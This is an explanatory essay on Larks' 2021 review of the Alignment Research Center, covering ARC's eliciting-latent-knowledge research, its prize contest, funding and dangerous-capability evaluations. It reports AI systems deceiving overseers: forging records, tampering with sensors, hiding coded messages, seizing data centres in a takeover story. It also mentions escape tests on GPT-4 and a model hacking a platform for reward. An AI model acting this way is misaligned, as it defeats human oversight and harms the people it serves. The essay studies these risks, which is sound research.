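# Larks' December 2021 review of the Alignment Research Center, and what ARC did next

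## What was Larks' review, and what did it say about ARC?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems try to do what the people responsible for them intend. By 2021 about thirty organisations were doing, funding or supporting this research, and their output ranged from mathematical papers to blog posts and policy memos. A private donor had little hope of reading it all, let alone interviewing the researchers. For six years a pseudonymous writer called Larks did much of that reading for donors and published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to use evidence to decide how to do good.

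Larks published "2021 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison", the last known survey in the series, on 23 December 2021. It includes a few paragraphs on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which the researcher Paul Christiano had founded that year. Those paragraphs summarise three of Christiano's posts, point to ARC's newest research in one sentence and discuss money in another. They do not assess at length ARC's best-known work, the report on eliciting latent knowledge, or make a detailed case for or against funding ARC.

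### How Larks judged organisations

Larks compared his role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities for donors, and to that of a securities analyst looking at possible investments. He had a background in institutional investment, which he thought explained why he put more weight on an organisation's past results than on its founder's brilliance.

For each organisation, Larks tried to judge the research it had produced between 1 December 2020 and 30 November 2021 and compare it with its budget, which gives a rough sense of average cost-effectiveness. He read the papers and wrote a short paragraph on each one he covered, but he gave no score and left readers to weigh the paragraphs against the spending figures.

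Most of his material was public, though he also emailed the organisations a few simple questions. He thought that relying on public material let readers verify most of what he wrote and avoided the bias of inside information, which tends to favour one's friends. However, he missed whatever researchers discussed only in private documents. He prioritised papers over outreach, partly because papers are easier to measure. He said he was not an expert and found wordy pieces easier to evaluate than technical ones, though he thought the technical ones were much more valuable. He generally did not check proofs.

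That last admission matters for an organisation that does theory. Flint, in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, admired the previous year's edition for drawing out advice on where to donate, which he thought much harder than summarising. But he noticed that much of this advice depended on judging which research really advances the understanding of AI safety. He had no idea how to judge this quickly, and suspected that it was hard even with several years' hindsight.

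The financial half of the method was simpler. Larks estimated each organisation's runway, the number of years it could operate on the money it already had:

runway = (cash and pledged funding) ÷ (next year's budget)

His entry on Ought, a San Francisco group that studied how to break hard-to-check tasks into easy-to-check ones, shows what a full set of figures looked like. Ought spent $1.2 million in 2020 and $1.4 million in 2021, and planned to spend about $2 million in 2022. It had around $3.8 million in cash and pledges, enough for 1.9 years at the planned 2022 rate. Because Ought's spending was growing, using the 2021 rate would have given a longer estimate of 2.7 years. Larks wrote in his introduction that he compared reserves with 2021 budgets, but his formula and worked figures use the year ahead. A donation link followed the figures.

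Larks called the calculation very naïve and used the result to judge urgency. He was sceptical of charities that said they needed more money to build reserves of much more than about 18 months. Ought had 23 months, somewhat more than that.

### ARC at the end of 2021

ARC was less than a year old when Larks wrote about it. Christiano (2021) introduced it on 27 April, in *Announcing the alignment research center*, as a nonprofit for "intent alignment", the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. He was then its only member. He planned to build a small team for theoretical work, and thought there was a good chance that it would lead to large improvements within a few years and that leading AI laboratories would adopt them.

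By December, Christiano had one research colleague, Mark Xu. On 14 December, nine days before the review appeared, they advertised for researchers in *ARC is hiring!* (Christiano and Xu, 2021). They wanted to hire one or two more people in early 2022, at salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 a year. They described ARC's aim as developing alignment strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning, and however the resulting models worked inside.

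The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted methods that would not make AI systems much weaker and that would work in every situation its researchers could plausibly imagine. ARC staff explained this unusually strict standard in a comment under the notice. Someone would propose an algorithm, and someone else would look for a plausible case in which it failed. They could nearly always find such a case without an experiment, so the work was almost all pen and paper. The staff also compared ARC with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older Berkeley group that does mathematical research on AI risk. They thought most MIRI researchers considered ARC's goal out of reach without some philosophical breakthrough, and put their own odds at perhaps 50-50.

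In his entry on OpenAI, Larks was suspicious of how Christiano had come to leave the company. He wrote that most of OpenAI's safety team left in December 2020. The larger group, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, went on to found the AI company Anthropic, while Christiano founded ARC. The departures were ostensibly unrelated to each other or to any trouble at OpenAI, but Larks could not fully make sense of the stated motives. He did not see why these people couldn't do the safety work they wanted to do at OpenAI. He added that OpenAI did not seem to have had replacements ready, though the researcher Jan Leike had since joined.

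The date is about a month too early for Christiano. In his announcement of ARC, he said that he had left at the end of January 2021, and according to the OpenAI Foundation's biography of him, he led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. The first commenters in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a discussion thread from the time, talk about Amodei's group and wonder what Christiano's team will do. A later commenter reports that Christiano announced his own exit the day before.

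Christiano had given his reasons for leaving OpenAI nearly eight months before the review came out. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session he held on 30 April and 1 May 2021, he said he left largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems, and OpenAI was not the best place for those. He had expected to return to such work eventually, and would probably have done so sooner if a colleague's departure had not left him managing the alignment team.

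Christiano also granted that the timing was not "a complete coincidence". Many of the people he talked with at OpenAI were leaving, so he had less to gain by staying. He also thought the upheaval was a good time to change his team's management, though he said this might be a rationalisation. So Larks' question has a reasonable answer in Christiano's case, and Larks was partly right to suspect that the exits were connected. People tend to be polite in public about former employers, but Christiano went beyond politeness by still recommending OpenAI to anyone who wanted to do applied alignment work. He was reluctant to speak for the others who left, so his answers do not settle Larks' doubt about Anthropic's founders.

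### The ARC entry

The entry begins by briefly describing ARC as an independent safety research organisation in Berkeley, working on Christiano's agenda of scaling up human oversight so that AI systems can be both well controlled and commercially competitive. Scaling oversight means helping people supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. ARC also stressed competitiveness, but the description omits ARC's demand for methods that work in every plausible case, which its staff thought set them apart from nearly everyone else.

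Larks then links, in a single sentence, to ARC's work on "aligning human and AI ontologies" and to a discussion of it. He neither summarised the work nor gave an opinion of it. An ontology here is the set of concepts a person or a model uses to represent the world. Larks almost certainly meant the report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), *Eliciting latent knowledge*, on how to get a model to reveal facts that it knows but its overseers cannot see. *ARC's first technical report* presents the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and calls this "closely related to ontology identification".

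The review was probably brief because of timing. ARC's report, its main work of 2021, came out on 14 December, two weeks after the review's period had closed. Larks did not give this as his reason, but he applied the same cut-off to Anthropic, whose first publication missed the window by one day, and put it off until the next year's review. He never wrote that review. Larks (2022), in *Larks's Quick takes*, announced in August that he was stopping because of the time it took, his conflicts of interest and the growing role of large donors.

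What Larks did summarise was three posts that Christiano had published between April and June:

- *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* offers ways to push training towards true explanations and away from imitations of human ones. Larks admitted that he did not exactly understand its second step. His summary also contains a slip, since it names this same post as the place where the problem is described. He probably meant the third post below.
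- *Another (outer) alignment failure story* imagines people handing more and more decisions to AI systems that they understand less and less. In Larks' telling, the systems eventually switch off all the cameras, and he could not quite see how that step fitted the rest.
- *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* concerns the risk that an AI learns to give persuasive accounts of its actions when its developers wanted true ones. Larks called it a simple post.

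These paragraphs are mostly description. Elsewhere in the review, Larks ended at least five summaries by calling the paper excellent, including one on imitation learning and one on European competition law. He didn't say this about any of Christiano's posts, but he made no substantial objection to them either. Two of his three comments are about his difficulty following the argument, which is honest but of little use to a donor.

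After the posts, Larks listed a written debate between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, over how abruptly AI will become far more capable. It was the only item under research that ARC people had contributed to elsewhere. Larks summarized it in the MIRI entry and found it very interesting, even though the two men sometimes struggled to locate the source of their disagreement. Another piece from the review's period, by Beth Barnes and Christiano, is in the OpenAI entry, so a donor judging Christiano's output for the year would have had to read three entries. That piece describes an obstacle to supervising AI systems by having them debate each other: some arguments are wrong in ways that even an honest debater cannot pinpoint for the judge.

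The finances section is one sentence long. ARC was not looking for donations, Larks wrote, but it was hiring.

Compared with the entry on Ought, this leaves out nearly everything. Larks gave no spending for 2021, no budget for 2022 and no reserves, so his runway formula can't be applied to ARC. He did report finances for other groups that weren't appealing for money, so the lack of an appeal doesn't by itself explain the omission. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, was not actively soliciting donations, but Larks reported that it had about $3.5 million in cash and two to three years of runway. He also printed MIRI's figures, though MIRI was not running a fundraiser. He did not say whether ARC had declined to share its numbers or whether he had not asked for them. Under the hiring notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked whether ARC's money came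 from Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field.

The review also leaves out ARC's staff numbers, although the hiring notice had made them public. Larks offered no overall opinion of ARC as an organisation, though he wrote that he had been very impressed with the past research of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and that the people he knew at Redwood Research, another Berkeley group, were pretty talented.

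### Conflicts of interest

Near the top of the review, Larks warned readers about his conflicts of interest. In earlier years he had set demanding standards on such conflicts and criticised other people for laxity. By 2021 he had accumulated many himself, and a separate ethical constraint prevented him from disclosing all of them individually. He told readers to assume he could have a conflict with any organisation he reviewed, which includes ARC.

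A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a warning covering every group was barely more useful than no warning. The commenter suggested labeling conflicts as either mild or moderate-to-strong, which would help donors who cared about them while keeping the details private. Larks agreed that this would be much more useful and said an earlier draft had done essentially that. But the other constraint made it difficult for him to reveal even that he had a conflict with a particular group.

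A bias would have had little effect on what Larks wrote about ARC, because he neither praised the organisation nor asked anyone to fund it. It could still have affected what he left out, which readers cannot check.

He also showed organisations drafts of their own sections before publishing. He named 22 whose representatives had seen one, including ARC, and said he might have forgotten others. ARC therefore had a chance to correct errors in its section or ask for changes, though Larks did not say whether it did either. OpenAI is not on his list. The wrong date for Christiano's departure is in OpenAI's section, which ARC may never have seen.

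## What was the research that the review pointed to?

Christiano's three posts and the report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) all address the difficulty of judging AI systems' work when people can't follow it. People have to rely on what they can observe, and a capable enough system can make the observations look good whatever actually happened.

### The failure story

In the alignment failure story that Christiano published in April 2021, machine learning systems take over factories, investment and military planning. Soon nobody understands the designs or the forecasts, so people train the systems on results, such as the balance in an account or the safety of a city in a war game. The early failures are small. An automated financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, drones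 let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the messages coming out of it.

People fix each failure by adding sensors and audits, and by penalising any system whose good report later turns out to be false. This works for a long time. But it trains the systems to aim for a record in which no trouble ever appears. Eventually machines build the sensors too, and people can no longer tell a real warning from a bogus one.

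Larks could not see how the ending fitted the rest. By that stage, the surest way to keep the record clean is to seize control of it, as the drones did in the war game. This time the machines do it across the whole world. They break into the sensors, take over the data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news forever, and they stop or kill anyone who might interfere.

Larks was right that people in the story hand over more and more decisions, and that life mostly improves while they worry. His account of the ending is less accurate. He called it a treacherous turn, which usually means that an AI with a hidden goal behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Christiano listed that as a different version of the story, and in the one he told, the systems pursue results that look good throughout. Larks also wrote that the cameras simply go off. In the story,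 the machines destroy some sensors, but the reports that people rely on show nothing wrong.

Christiano thought the story made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. One reader asked why no inspector AI would earn a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that the plot would have to look harmless to people even after someone had pointed out every problem with it, and agreed that this was a big part of why the story was gloomier than he expected the future to be.

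### Asking the AI what it knows

If people can't trust the cameras, they could ask the AI. In June, Christiano considered the simplest way to do this in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. A developer trains a system to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world, using questions that people can answer reliably. The developer hopes the system will answer other questions honestly too. If it bought a stock because it expected a merger, it should mention the merger.

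From this training, a system could learn either to translate what it knows into plain language or to predict what a person would say. Both habits give the right answers in training, but the second fails on questions that people could not have answered themselves. Christiano's impression was that many optimistic machine learning researchers expected to find some way to make systems learn the first, honest habit.

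Larks described the strategy as making AIs explain what they are doing, with the risk that they learn to be persuasive rather than truthful. He was right about the risk, but Christiano wrote that he wanted the AI to report facts about the world, not explain its decisions. Asking for facts is more modest because people can often say clearly what would make the answer true.

In his summary of the May post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Larks named it as the source of both the problem and the proposed solution. He almost certainly meant the June post, which Christiano began by saying that his previous post had tried to patch a naive strategy without clearly stating what it was. Larks' sentence isn't quite false, because the May post has its own section on the problem.

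### The three-step proposal and its confusing second step

In May, Christiano had proposed three changes to training that might produce the honest habit. He measured a model's complexity in bits and assumed that training favours simpler models. Suppose a model's picture of the world takes perhaps a trillion bits. Translating that picture honestly into language takes another 10,000 bits, because the translator has to include the meanings of words. Predicting human answers takes only another 1,000, because the picture already includes people and how they talk. Training would favour the predictor of human answers by 9,000 bits.

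Step 1 removes this disadvantage. The model gets two answering parts, or heads, one for honest translation and one for predicting people. The training procedure first settles both heads and half of the world picture. It then fills in the other half, including how people behave, on the condition that the two heads agree on the training questions. Very few possible models of human behaviour would satisfy that condition, about one in 2^10,000. Requiring agreement therefore supplies 10,000 bits of information about people, which the model no longer has to specify separately:

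(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

That is what the predictor of human answers cost by itself. Honesty no longer costs extra, but nothing favours it yet.

Step 2, which Larks admitted he did not exactly understand, is supposed to break the tie. Christiano used two ways of labelling the training data. In the simple process, a person on the spot answers the question. In the complex process, people work out the best answer they can from camera footage, other witnesses' answers and computer records, perhaps with help from AI systems. A small dataset contains cases where the person on the spot was right. A larger one adds some cases where that person was wrong and the complex process caught the mistake. The two heads must agree on the small dataset, but the head that will answer questions must also get the larger one right.

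A head that copies the person on the spot now fails, because it repeats the person's mistakes. A head that copies the complex process passes, and this is the dangerous rival, since it would go wrong wherever the complex process can be fooled. Christiano bet that this head would be harder to learn, because the complex process can involve AI helpers as large as the model itself, which the model can't easily simulate. He supposed that it would take 2,000 bits, against 1,000 for copying the person on the spot.

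After the saving from Step 1, pairing an honest head with a copy of the person on the spot takes N + 1,000 bits. Copying the complex process with both heads takes N + 2,000. Christiano also had to assume that copies of the two labelling processes would agree with each other fairly often by chance. Otherwise, pairing those two copies would bring a large saving of its own. He called his assumptions "somewhat-heroic", but if they all hold, honest answers are favoured by 1,000 bits.

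Step 3 deals with bad labels, because even a few errors would eventually reward the model for predicting people. Christiano suggested training only on comparisons where people are confident that one answer is better. He also hoped to use the model to help people find their mistakes.

Larks summarised all this as pushing training towards true explanations in several ways, including sequential training and a mini training set of extra-reliable answers. Sequential training is a fair description of Step 1. The mini training set is roughly the handful of hard cases in Step 2, but Larks did not say that their purpose is to make copying an ordinary person a losing strategy. His difficulty is understandable, since several readers were confused in the comments and Christiano warned at the top that most people should wait for a clearer version.

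By June Christiano did not think the proposal had succeeded, though he remained fairly optimistic that some approach would work. A follow-up written with his help, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, identified numerous problems and patched some of them. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano separated the human's model of the world from the AI's. An ideal human takes what they have observed, works out what to believe and puts it into words. The AI may reason with quite different concepts, in which case it is unclear how to put its beliefs into the human's words. This became the central problem of the ELK report.

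### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues set the problem in a vault that guards a diamond. The vault has so many locks, sensors and moving parts that only an AI can operate it. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts the footage the camera would then record. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for plans that lead to footage they would like.

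Some of those plans may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks fine. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that footage correctly without somehow representing the tampering, so the information is inside the model. To extract it, the developers attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal work and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that matters.

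Two quite different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and says whether that is inside the vault.
- The human simulator looks only at the plan and the footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

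In the easy cases, what a person would conclude is also what happened, so the two reporters give identical answers and get identical scores. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. Otherwise, the reporters' answers differ only when a powerful AI finds a form of tampering that people can't detect, in which case the translator reports a theft and the simulator reports that all is well. Asking the reporter whether it is honest does not help. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a model that answers yes because that is the answer its human questioner is likely to believe.

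These are the two habits from the June post, in a setting where the camera can be fooled, as in the April story. The report contributed a statement of the problem precise enough for people to propose solutions and for others to refute them. It presents ARC's routine of proposal and counterexample as a game between a builder and a breaker.

In one round, the builder suggests having one person operate the vault and try to fool a second person who is watching. The operator then labels the data, since they know what they did. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, so training should push it towards direct translation.

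The breaker replies that the strategy could produce a human simulator that is more thorough but still not honest. This simulator imitates an observer who patiently checks for all 100 weaknesses, so it matches the operator's labels. Then a superhuman AI attacks the camera using some fact about transistors that no human knows. The simulator's model of the observer doesn't include this attack, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

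The report then considers using AI to help people understand more. In the worst case, though, the model that predicts best contains nothing like the concepts "diamond" or "robber". Someone would still have to work out which parts of the model correspond to the things people care about. The report calls this problem ontology identification.

### What Larks could have judged in nine days

Larks' sentence and the ELK report both mention ontologies, which suggests that his link led to the report. He also linked once to the work and once to a discussion, which fits how ARC released the report, as an online document with a separate announcement where ARC took questions throughout December. Christiano's earlier post on mismatched world models is the most likely alternative, but Larks cited Christiano's other posts by title, and here he seems to be referring to something new.

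Nine days was enough time to understand the report, but not to judge where it would lead. Holden Karnofsky, who was then on ARC's board and had never written machine learning code, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours in total studying the problem and devising proposals. ARC considered his proposals worth $15,000 in prizes, though he was not eligible. But he had discussed the report with its authors before it came out, so a newcomer might have needed longer.

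Larks could therefore have explained the puzzle, checked whether a few of the counterexamples made sense and told donors that ARC had no solution. He could also have recorded, for donors to check later, that the authors were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. He could not have known whether outsiders would find something ARC had missed, because that was only tested over the next two months.

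### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for ways of solving the problem. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers proposals sent in before 14 January. ARC assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. It reported eight winners, but its list names only seven people, with Jacob Hilton appearing twice.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a final total of $274,000. This almost certainly includes the first $70,000, because ARC presented it as the total for January and February, and the final list of winners repeats several names from the first round.

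A proposal could win a prize by getting past every counterexample that ARC had already listed. ARC then found a new counterexample to each winning approach, so it was rewarding progress rather than solutions to the problem.

The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers are useful to a second AI, such as one trying to guess the predictor's internal state. A direct translator should do well at this because its answers contain real information about what is going on. But a dishonest reporter could hide coded information in its choice of words, or in claims about things people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

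Another winning proposal used the example of a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until the movement falls between two frames. The world barely changes between the last two attempts, yet the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps. But the predictor may store its knowledge in a form where small changes greatly alter the meaning, as adding "not" to a sentence does. An honest translator's answers would then jump too.

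Another group of winners proposed training a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors, hoping that a reporter that starts honest will stay honest. ARC connected this with an optimistic view common among machine learning researchers, much like the one Christiano had described in June. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops an entirely new way of modelling the world. Honestly translating the new part of the model could take more work than simulating a human, so the reporter might end up honest about some things and not others.

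The number and quality of the entries surprised the Alignment Research Center, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen. But most explored approaches its researchers had already considered, which suggests that ARC had been fairly thorough and that a quick solution was less likely.

### Is the worst case the right test?

After the contest, one outside critic questioned the rule that a single counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, and found it more natural to rank proposals by how likely they are to work. The critic also wanted ARC to explain more clearly how ELK fits into a wider plan for alignment and which parts of the problem it does not cover. Christiano addressed some of these questions in comments, including under an essay arguing that various alignment plans miss the hard parts of the problem.

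In the report, ARC defends the rule mainly by arguing that a method that works on AI systems of about human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. Simple imagined cases also let researchers reject bad ideas in an afternoon, without waiting for experiments. ARC has acknowledged that this approach may completely miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic models.

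The worst-case rule is good for finding out whether anyone has a guaranteed solution, but poor for choosing an imperfect method to use in the meantime. The contest suggests that this drawback is considerable. One group of winners proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter saw it. ARC rejected the idea because the best compression might rely on simulating a human, but it was not sure that this was computationally feasible, and it expected that in practice the compressor would use something like direct translation in places. An engineer might well want to try the method anyway.

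ARC kept working on ELK after the contest. It later described *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, its paper on estimating quantities without a full proof, as central to its approach. At the end of 2024, ARC still directed visitors to its website to the 2021 report for an explanation of its agenda and methods. This work also led to ARC's later theoretical programme to predict a network's behaviour from its internal structure.

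## Was there a case for donating to ARC?

Larks told donors that ARC was hiring but not looking for donations. Anyone deciding whether to give anyway needed to know whether ARC's work was good, whether more money would have produced more of it, and whether a small donor with no inside knowledge was the right person to provide that money.

An excellent research group may have more money than it can use, and a group that badly needs money may still be a poor choice for outside donors who can't tell whether it is any good. Larks separated quality from need for funding in his entry on Redwood Research, where he praised the staff he knew but reported that the group did not expect to produce a lot more with more funding. He did not do the same for ARC, but the high salaries in its hiring notice suggest that it was short of people rather than cash.

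### Who should pay for a new organisation

Larks thought that the newer an organisation is, the more of its money should come from people who know it closely. Outsiders must judge mainly by results, and a new group has few. Once it has published enough for outsiders to judge, it can turn to a larger pool of less expert donors, much as a startup relies on investors close to it before it sells shares to the public. Larks accepted that this puts young groups at a disadvantage, but thought it was the right approach for donors without close ties to them.

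Larks also thought that many funders look for someone very clever who understands the problem, and then back that person. He saw a lot of merit in this, but worried that it gives too much money to persuasive talkers and to the funders' own acquaintances. He thought even well-connected donors should pay more attention to past results, to help overcome their biases.

ARC doesn't fit either argument neatly. It was a new organisation, so by Larks' rule outsiders should have left it to insiders. But Christiano had been publicly active in the field for years. In 2014, before his time at OpenAI, he co-founded AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop. Larks also described some of Ought's early research as in Christiano's style. Donors could therefore have backed Christiano for his past work, which makes Larks' worry about brilliant founders less of an objection here.

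Some of the worry remains, though, because success inside a large, well-equipped company is weak evidence that someone can build a theory group from nothing. Much of Christiano's record was also arguments that outsiders find hard to judge. Even Larks, who read far more of this literature than most donors would, had trouble following some of them. A donor with less time would have had to rely on Christiano's reputation among people who knew him.

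The best argument against Larks' rule is that if every donor waits for results, a good young group may close before it has any. Larks would leave these groups to insiders, but insiders are few, and by his own account they tend to favour people they know. He also noted that Open Philanthropy was so dominant that almost everyone able to evaluate it independently had either taken its money or might want to. A promising group that insiders overlooked could therefore go unfunded under his rule. ARC was unlikely to be overlooked, since Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy sat on its board.

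### Where Larks gave his own money

Larks ended the review with his own donation decision, written in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. He wanted readers to reach their own conclusions before decoding his. He had conflicts of interest, so he said the decision was not a recommendation.

Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants to individuals and small projects, many of them in AI safety. His second choice would probably have been the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which helps university research groups with things that are hard to arrange inside a university, such as hiring engineers. BERI was asking the public for donations and had enough money to operate for 1.2 years.

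Larks wrote that many of the groups doing the best research were not attractive places to donate that year. Many were companies or already had strong funding for their plans, and others disclosed too little for him to evaluate them. He named no examples, so readers can't tell whether he had ARC in mind.

Donors who can't judge a young group or an unknown researcher can give to the LTFF, whose managers are better placed to do so. Larks calculated that the fund granted about $4.96 million in 2021, and that 85% of the money went to grants he would have made himself. The LTFF was also the clear favourite when he asked organisations which group other than their own they would most like to see funded. He wanted it to have enough money that skilled researchers could confidently build careers on its grants.

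But Larks' choice seems inconsistent with his demand for disclosure. He criticised the LTFF because the total on its website was about eight months out of date and missed 55 grants worth roughly $3.5 million. He gave anyway, because the managers had shown him enough in private and he knew two of the four reasonably well. Most readers of his review, which he wrote for outsiders, had neither advantage.

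### ARC's money after 2021

ARC's tax returns contain most of the figures that Larks did not include. Grantable republishes the figures for 2021, Intellispect those for 2022, and Siviq those for 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Contributions received | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.48 million | $0.15 million | $0.32 million |
| 2022 | $4.47 million | $1.43 million | $3.36 million |
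| 2023 | $10.04 million | $6.27 million | $7.13 million |
| 2024 | $5.22 million | $9.05 million | $3.30 million |

ARC ended 2021 with about $324,000, enough to cover less than three months of its 2022 spending. The shortest runway Larks listed for any group was half a year, for AI Impacts. By this measure, ARC looked like the most urgent case in the review, although it wasn't looking for donations.

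ARC almost certainly expected money that was not yet on its books. It paid Mark Xu $365,792 in 2022, more than its total assets at the end of 2021, while Christiano took no salary. Larks' formula includes pledges, so with full information he would probably have calculated a longer runway. Some of the 2022 spending also went to the ELK prizes and a new project to evaluate AI systems, which ARC may not have budgeted for in December.

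The public copies of the returns don't name ARC's donors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $265,000 for general support in March 2022, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* cites the funder's database for a total of over $260,000 by July. That was about 6% of the contributions ARC received that year.

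Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who funds much AI safety work, apparently gave far more. According to Longterm Wiki, the donation tracker OpenBook lists $2.18 million from Tallinn and $72,000 from the LTFF, the fund that Larks chose. These figures are less certain because they come from a tracker and not from the donors.

ARC received another $1.25 million in 2022 from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Larks had expected the foundation, which was just starting up when he wrote, to make large and thoughtful grants. FTX collapsed that November, leaving customers unable to recover their money. ARC decided that the grant morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and set it aside (ARC, *Funding from FTX*, 2022).

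This is consistent with ARC's accounts, which show a liability of exactly $1.25 million at the end of 2022. Its net assets for the year add up only if the $4.47 million in contributions excludes the grant. In a 2024 update, ARC reported that it had returned the money to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

### What a small gift would have done

ARC found the decision about the FTX money easy, partly because it had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". That statement is the best available evidence on whether ARC needed small donors. The grant was worth almost 90% of ARC's spending in 2022, and ARC expected to replace it without trouble. An extra $1,000 in December 2021 would probably have saved a larger donor $1,000. The gift's effect would then have depended on what the larger donor did with the savings, which the small donor could not control.

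A donor impressed by the ELK report might also have ended up funding evaluations. ARC hired six people for its evaluations project in 2022, and that project soon outgrew the theory work. In 2024, ARC spent $1.9 million on theory and $6.6 million on evaluations, including nearly $4.6 million that it handed over when the evaluations team became a separate organisation, METR. METR took in $13.6 million that year, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, probably including the money from ARC. Some donors to ARC may have been glad to support evaluations, but they could not have judged that work by reading about ELK.

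After the split, a donation was more likely to pay for theory. ARC had about $3.2 million in cash at the end of 2024. Its theory work cost $1.9 million that year, or $2.4 million with all of ARC's overheads included. At those rates the cash would last 16 to 20 months, close to the roughly 18 months that Larks considered a reasonable reserve. Unless ARC had pledges, the runway was probably shorter, because it had hired three full-time researchers during the year.

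ARC now accepts gifts from the public. ARC's *Donating via every.org* recommends that platform for gifts of up to $50,000 and asks larger donors to get in touch. ARC also has a fundraiser page there for its theory project, but treats the gifts as unrestricted. Donors planning to give more than $10,000 can ask to restrict how ARC uses the money. Neither page gives a fundraising target or explains what ARC would do with more money. ARC spent only $4,288 on fundraising in 2024.

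### Christiano's estimate of ARC's value

In August 2026 Christiano returned to lead ARC and estimated what its work might be worth. In *Returning to ARC*, he gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals require methods that automatically explain how trained AI models behave and predict behaviour that testing can't reveal. Including smaller benefits, he thought ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%:

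20% − 19.6% = 0.4 percentage points

0.4 ÷ 20 = 0.02, or 2% of the risk

In other words, ARC would have about one chance in 250 of preventing a takeover that would otherwise happen. Christiano did not show how he got from a 10% chance of success to a 2% cut in risk, but he assumed that success would reduce the risk by a lot and that ARC's work now makes success significantly more likely. For example, if ARC's work raised the chance of success from 5% to 10%, and success would remove 40% of the risk, the extra five percentage points would cut the risk by 2%. If success would remove only 10% of the risk, the cut would be 0.5%, and a 20% risk would fall to 19.9%.

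The estimate also depends on how likely it is that the world will need what ARC is trying to build. Christiano put a 20–30% chance on existing safety methods breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC as a backup for that case. If they hold up, the main danger is that developers fail to use workable methods well enough. In the comments, he called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

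This is the director's own estimate, and he published it in a post that he also used to recruit staff. He passed up other work to return, which suggests he believes it, but others would need to check his assumptions before relying on it.

Christiano estimated the value of ARC's work as a whole, but a donor also needs to know what an additional dollar would achieve. If that work cost $15 million over three years, each million would buy a reduction of about 0.027 percentage points on average. The last million might buy much less if ARC lacked people more than money. Under "How to help", Christiano asked for an automation lead and a chief of staff. He did not ask for donations, though the chief of staff's duties would include funding.

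Christiano added that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance its researchers will know within 6 to 12 months. A donor who follows Larks' rule could therefore wait for early results. Waiting would do harm if ARC ran short of money in the meantime, but nothing in Christiano's post indicates that it will.

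## What did ARC become after 2021?

After the review, ARC tested AI companies' models for dangerous abilities, which Larks' entry had not foreseen, and kept working on the theory behind ELK. The testers later left to form their own organisation. By 2025 the theoretical work had become an attempt to predict what a neural network will do by analysing its internal structure, with less computation than running it many times would take.

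### Testing other people's models

In September 2022, ARC advertised for a researcher and an engineer to join an evaluations project, according to *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page listing posts about the organisation. Beth Barnes, Christiano's co-author on the 2021 piece about debate, led the group, which became ARC Evals.

In March 2023, Barnes wrote about the tests for dangerous capabilities that the group had run on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The group tested whether GPT-4 could escape human control, and Christopher King reported in the title of a post that month that it "failed to do so". In August, Barnes announced a report on agents (language models that act on their own) working through realistic tasks.

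King's headline was good news about one model, but such a test covers only the model the testers have and the tools they give it. Three years later, in *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gave the example of a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get reward.

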